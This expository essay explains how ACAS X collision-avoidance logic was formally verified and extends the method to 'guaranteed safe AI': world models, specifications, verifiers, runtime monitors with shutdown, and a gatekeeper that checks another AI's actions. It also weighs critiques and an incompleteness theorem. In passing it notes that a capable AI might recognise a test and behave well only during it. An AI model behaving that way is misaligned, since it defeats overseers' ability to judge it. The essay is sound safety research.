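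Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second (about 545 mph). The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot accelerates at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, as the FAA's specification assumes.

| Pilot's response | Time until she is 100 feet above the intruder | Distance needed when the advisory comes |
|---|---|---|
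| Immediate | 5.6 s | 4,900 ft |
| After 3 s of level flight | 8.6 s | 7,300 ft |
| After 3 s of accelerating downwards at *g*/3 | 17.1 s | 14,100 ft |

The third row shows the worst case that Jeannin and colleagues considered in their 2015 comparison, in which the pilot is already starting a descent when the advisory comes. The distance is nearly double that in the second row.

They modeled an encounter as a loop. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one that is safe from the present position, the pilot picks any acceleration the advisory allows, and the aircraft move according to differential equations until the next decision. The theorem states that if the intruder starts in a safe region, no near-collision can occur, however many times the loop repeats. They checked every step of the proof with a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. *Automating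 Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that such a proof takes hundreds of hours of human work and presents an automatic way to derive a formula for the safe region.

If both aircraft fly straight and the intruder's path would pass n feet to one side, one can still treat the encounter as head-on, but with a smaller puck of radius √(500² − n²) feet. At 300 feet to the side, the radius is 400 feet. Beyond 500 feet, the intruder's path misses the puck.

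### Checking 648 billion entries

The table stores scores for about 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues compared the table's advice for each combination with the safe regions. They called a combination a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory would have met it.

With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 2.3% of the combinations were counterexamples. The other 97.7% cannot all be counted as safe, because they include combinations in which no advisory met the condition. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, counted these separately in a test limited to the roughly 196 billion combinations in which no advisory was already in force. About 15 billion were counterexamples, and another 10 to 13 billion had no provably safe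 advisory, depending on how the pilot behaved. The table's advice met the condition in about 86% of the combinations tested.

None of these percentages is the probability of a collision, because the designers placed the table's entries closer together where the danger is greater, and most flights never come near another aircraft.

In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder, 600 feet above her, is descending at 1,500. If both carried on, they would pass 20 seconds later, about 560 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If she levels off as the model assumes, she climbs only another 68 feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass about 32 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already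 correcting it. In a similar case, the researchers traced the fault to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which led the designers to improve the timing.

Many other counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, but the safety condition required the first advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. When the designers objected, Jeannin and colleagues added a weaker condition, "safeable", which an advisory meets if it is safe or can still be corrected by a later one. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the table.

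The remaining cases are more worrying, because a later advisory may not be able to correct the first. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above the pilot and coming down at 3,000 feet per minute. The table's advisory is to keep descending, but the strongest descent advisory ACAS X can issue is 2,500 feet per minute, so she can't descend as fast as the intruder. With an advisory to climb, the two would have passed safely.

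### What the aircraft theorem assumes

The comparison with the table covered every stored entry, but Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. Real aircraft are nearly always between the stored positions, where ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring entries. An advisory can score best there even if it is best at none of the surrounding entries. The comparison also left out corrections that ACAS X makes during flight, for example near the ground.

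The theorem holds only if the pilot obeys the advisory within the assumed time. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Proofs of this kind do not cover a crew that follows the controller instead of TCAS.

The theorem also holds only if the intruder flies straight and keeps its vertical speed. If the intruder's pilot in the level encounter above sees the danger and starts to climb at the same time and rate, the vertical gap between the aircraft remains zero. The theorem remains true because the case falls outside its assumption. If both aircraft carry the system, ACAS X can coordinate their advice so that they don't both climb, but the model leaves out this coordination too. Jeannin and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that most planes fly in straight lines most of the time. That is true of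 ordinary flight, but the assumption is less safe in the few seconds after two pilots notice each other.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre independently and the pilot must be able to avoid it whatever it does. They had to limit the intruder's manoeuvres instead, because a pilot cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. The earlier theorem covers every permitted way of following a safe advisory, while theirs guarantees only that at least one manoeuvre will avoid a collision, and the pilot still has to make it.

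### From aircraft to general AI

The ACAS X proof has a model of how aircraft move, a definition of what must not happen, and a program that checks the argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the same three parts for advanced AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as one in a million per year.

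Their main argument for this approach is that testing can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers may miss a fault, and a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers who understood the theory better brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory in general, but it is less helpful for AI because an AI system, unlike a bridge, might search for conditions that its designers forgot.

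The proposal covers a wider range of world models than the word "guaranteed" may suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues rank these models by how much safety each would give. A simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. They expect different things to need different kinds of model, so an engineer might describe a robot's sensors rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

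### Three answers to an incomplete model

The definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification. As nobody can list these exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating what could happen. The logic is simple:

Real ⊆ Model and Model ⊆ Safe, therefore Real ⊆ Safe

Here, Real is the set of things that can actually happen, Model is the set that the world model allows, and Safe is the set that the specification accepts. If the model allows more than can actually happen, the proof may become harder, but a completed proof still holds. The ACAS X researchers used such a model when they let the pilot accelerate downwards for three seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach especially for modelling people, since they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand.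 The world model would contain a set of things each person might do, and the verifier would have to check them all.

Choosing a set of the right size is difficult. If a household robot's world model allows people to do anything, someone may jump in front of the robot at any moment, and the verifier can't prove that any movement is safe. If the model leaves out children who hide under blankets, the proof may succeed even though Real is no longer a subset of Model.

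A second remedy is to spread probability over several world models instead of trusting one:

P(harm) = Σ P(M | data) × P(harm | M)

Suppose that, given the evidence, a model in which a new drug is harmless has a 99% probability, and a model in which it injures one patient in ten has a 1% probability. The estimated risk of injury is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A more cautious verifier could require safety under both models and reject the drug. But if the drug is dangerous only when taken with a certain food, and neither model includes diet, the estimated risk is still 0.1%.

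The paper also gives a formula for a model that may fail altogether. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01%, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The formula is correct, but ε is hard to estimate because it depends on the model's unknown gaps.

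Errors in a machine-learned model can also affect which plans the system chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of such models, that errors can build up over a long prediction and that a planner may favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. For instance, if a model wrongly rates one dangerous plan in a million as excellent, a person who tries a few plans will probably never encounter one, but a program that searches a billion plans for the best score may well select one. An average error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be a poor estimate of ε.

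The remaining safeguard is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running, and to switch the system off or hand control to a simpler backup if they appear. This can catch errors that nobody foresaw, as long as they affect something the monitor measures and there is still time to act. If an aircraft suddenly turned, the monitor could detect within seconds that the straight-line assumption had failed, but a drug's side effects might take years to appear.

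### A machine that makes DNA

One of the paper's proposed applications is a machine that makes DNA to order. Biologists use such machines for research and medicine, but someone could also order material for a dangerous pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss an easy version, in which the machine provably can't make certain pathogens, and a much more ambitious one, in which an AI system judges the risk of any sequence.

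| | Machine with a list of banned sequences | Machine that judges risk |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the machine turns an order into a molecule | How the structure of molecules relates to disease |
| Specification | Never make anything on the list | Refuse sequences that could help to cause harm, and accept beneficial ones |
| Verifier's task | Prove that the machine refuses every match | Show that the risk of each sequence is below a cautious limit |

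In the easy version, a customer sends a sequence, the software compares it with the list, and the machine starts only if nothing matches. The rule is

make(x) → ¬banned(x)

Engineers could prove this with the methods of the previous section, as long as nobody can bypass the software to operate the machine. The proof would cover every possible order, but it would not rule out a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a customer ordering harmless-looking pieces from two companies and joining them.

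The ambitious version is meant to deal with new sequences. The world model would have to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in a human body, with some measure of its own uncertainty. The verifier would then allow the order only if

P(harm | x) ≤ δ

where δ is a limit that society has chosen. If biologists know little about a family of molecules, an honest model gives wide margins and the machine refuses the order. This would be safe, but it could also block the research from which biologists would learn more. If the model is wrongly confident, the machine makes the molecule and the customer receives a certificate with it.

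The easy version therefore gives a strong proof of a modest claim about sequences of letters. The ambitious version is closer to what people want, but most of the difficulty is in the biology, which the verifier takes as given. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler applications may succeed even if the ambitious ones don't.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to support this line of research. ARIA planned to develop a "gatekeeper", a system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them.

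### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees of this kind cannot be obtained for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only if the symbols describe the world correctly, much as Smith argued in the 1980s. According to Dickson, the human body and human society are too complex to describe well enough, and even with perfect equations, nobody could measure their present state in sufficient detail.

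The paper concedes part of this. It treats present-day physics as completely accurate for many purposes, but a footnote adds that even a perfect model of physics can't settle whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to learn from observation. The climate is an even harder case. One proposed application is an AI system that designs interventions which "verifiably stabilise the climate system" without damaging the ecosystem. It is hard to imagine what would persuade an ecologist that a world model contained everything relevant.

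Nora Ammann, who coordinated the paper with Ben Goldhaber, has defended the approach against critics. The paper gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty that the modellers know about, such as a badly measured quantity, but not for factors missing from the model, such as the food that neither drug model included.

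Another reply is that an AI system can only carry out a complicated, dangerous plan if it can predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good world models must be possible too. But attackers and defenders need different knowledge. A burglar has to find only one unlocked window, while an owner who wants to prove that the house is secure has to know about all of them. An AI system could also have an excellent world model that no person can read, whereas the proposal calls for world models that people can audit.

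Proponents of verifying AI against a world model reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong. A world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Proponents also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to verify a system, nobody can be sure by other means that the system is safe.

This is the best of the three replies, and ACAS X supports it. The assumption that intruders fly straight was stated openly, and six years later a team that included Platzer, one of the original authors, removed it. But the reply leaves out an advantage of real-world testing. A test flight takes place among real pilots, weather and faulty sensors, including everything the modellers left out, so it can reveal problems that nobody had written down. Proofs are likely to miss those problems, though testing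 is likely to miss rare events. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both testing and proofs are necessary and recommend a portfolio of methods.

Dickson's objection therefore counts heavily against a guarantee about the climate or society and much less against one about a machine with a list. Collision avoidance falls in between, because the equations for an aircraft's climb are reliable and most of the doubt is about what the two pilots will do.

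### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict what happens, so someone still has to define which outcomes are unacceptable. For aircraft, the puck defines them with two numbers. The definition is crude because it allows aircraft to pass 101 feet apart and doesn't cover injuries to passengers in a sudden climb, but pilots and regulators can work with it.

General AI systems have nothing like the puck. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then have to read a neural network's beliefs, which nobody can yet do reliably. In some cases, people who knew all the facts would still disagree about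 whether there was any harm.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, for example, treat an action as harmful if it causes someone to be worse off than some default. This handles many cases well, but someone has to choose the default. Suppose an AI system sends a city's last free ambulance to a heart attack instead of a broken leg. The system harmed the person with the broken leg if the default is that everyone who calls gets an ambulance, but it harmed nobody if the default is that no ambulance comes. The same logic gives either verdict, depending on a judgement people made beforehand.

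A simpler measure, such as the number of patients who return to hospital within a month, can stand in for harm. In ordinary use, fewer returns may well mean better care. But a system that searches for ways to reduce the number might do so by discouraging patients from coming back. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the better a system is at planning, the more accurate its specification may have to be.

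They suggest several ways to make the task easier. Developers can write conditions that are stricter than necessary, at the expense of some usefulness. They can also specify how a whole system should behave without specifying each part. For instance, nobody can define exactly what a car's camera software should recognise as a pedestrian, but it is fairly clear that the car must not hit one. A third option is to have AI systems propose specifications and look for situations where two proposals give different results. This last option seems the most practical, because people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to write a general rule, but it only covers situations that the AI systems can describe.

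The paper also points out that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so they share this problem. But a developer who guarantees against "harm" promises more than one who reports test results, and so needs a better definition of harm.

### A theorem about what no verifier can prove

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification also has a mathematical limit that better models and faster computers could never remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

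Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and the policy into one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy on this input". The verifier is a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. According to the theorem, every such verifier has a limit beyond which, for large enough n, it can't prove any statement of the form

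P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

To prove this, suppose the verifier could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then one could write a program that goes through all the proofs, stops at the first one for a given n, and prints the x it mentions. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n bits, so for large n its length is less than n. But the verifier has proved that no program of length n or less can print x, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin proved the original version of this result, without the policy, in 1974.

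The theorem doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. It is about proving both that x complies and that x is complex. To approve an action, a verifier only has to prove that it complies.

An earlier section gave the rule that an agent may refund less than $500. Suppose a customer asks for $300 and pastes a million random characters into the comment field. The request is enormously complex, and the verifier probably can't prove that it is. But it can still check that 300 is less than 500 and approve the refund. The same goes for any policy that a program can always check in finite time. If the case complies, the record of the program's steps is a proof that it does, however complex the case is.

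If an agent has 16 possible actions and the policy depends on ten yes/no facts, a program can check all 16 × 2¹⁰, or 16,384, combinations before the agent is used. Random text elsewhere in the input makes it more complex but adds no combinations. The ACAS X safety condition covers infinitely many positions, but once the researchers had rewritten it without "for all t", checking a given position took only simple arithmetic.

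Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible because it saves the verifier from finding the proof. But it also exposes a flaw in the paper's conclusion. In the paper, a verifier certifies a case if a valid proof of P(x) exists. If no such proof existed for complex cases, there would be no proof to attach to their outputs.

Some policies concern everything a program will ever do, such as "this program never sends the file, however long it runs". Mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no verifier that proves only true statements can prove every true statement of this kind about every possible program. An agent allowed to write and run any code can therefore produce harmless programs that a given verifier can't approve. The verifier can refuse those programs and still never approve a bad one. ACAS X's safe regions have a milder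 form of the same flaw, since they exclude a few positions from which the aircraft could not collide.
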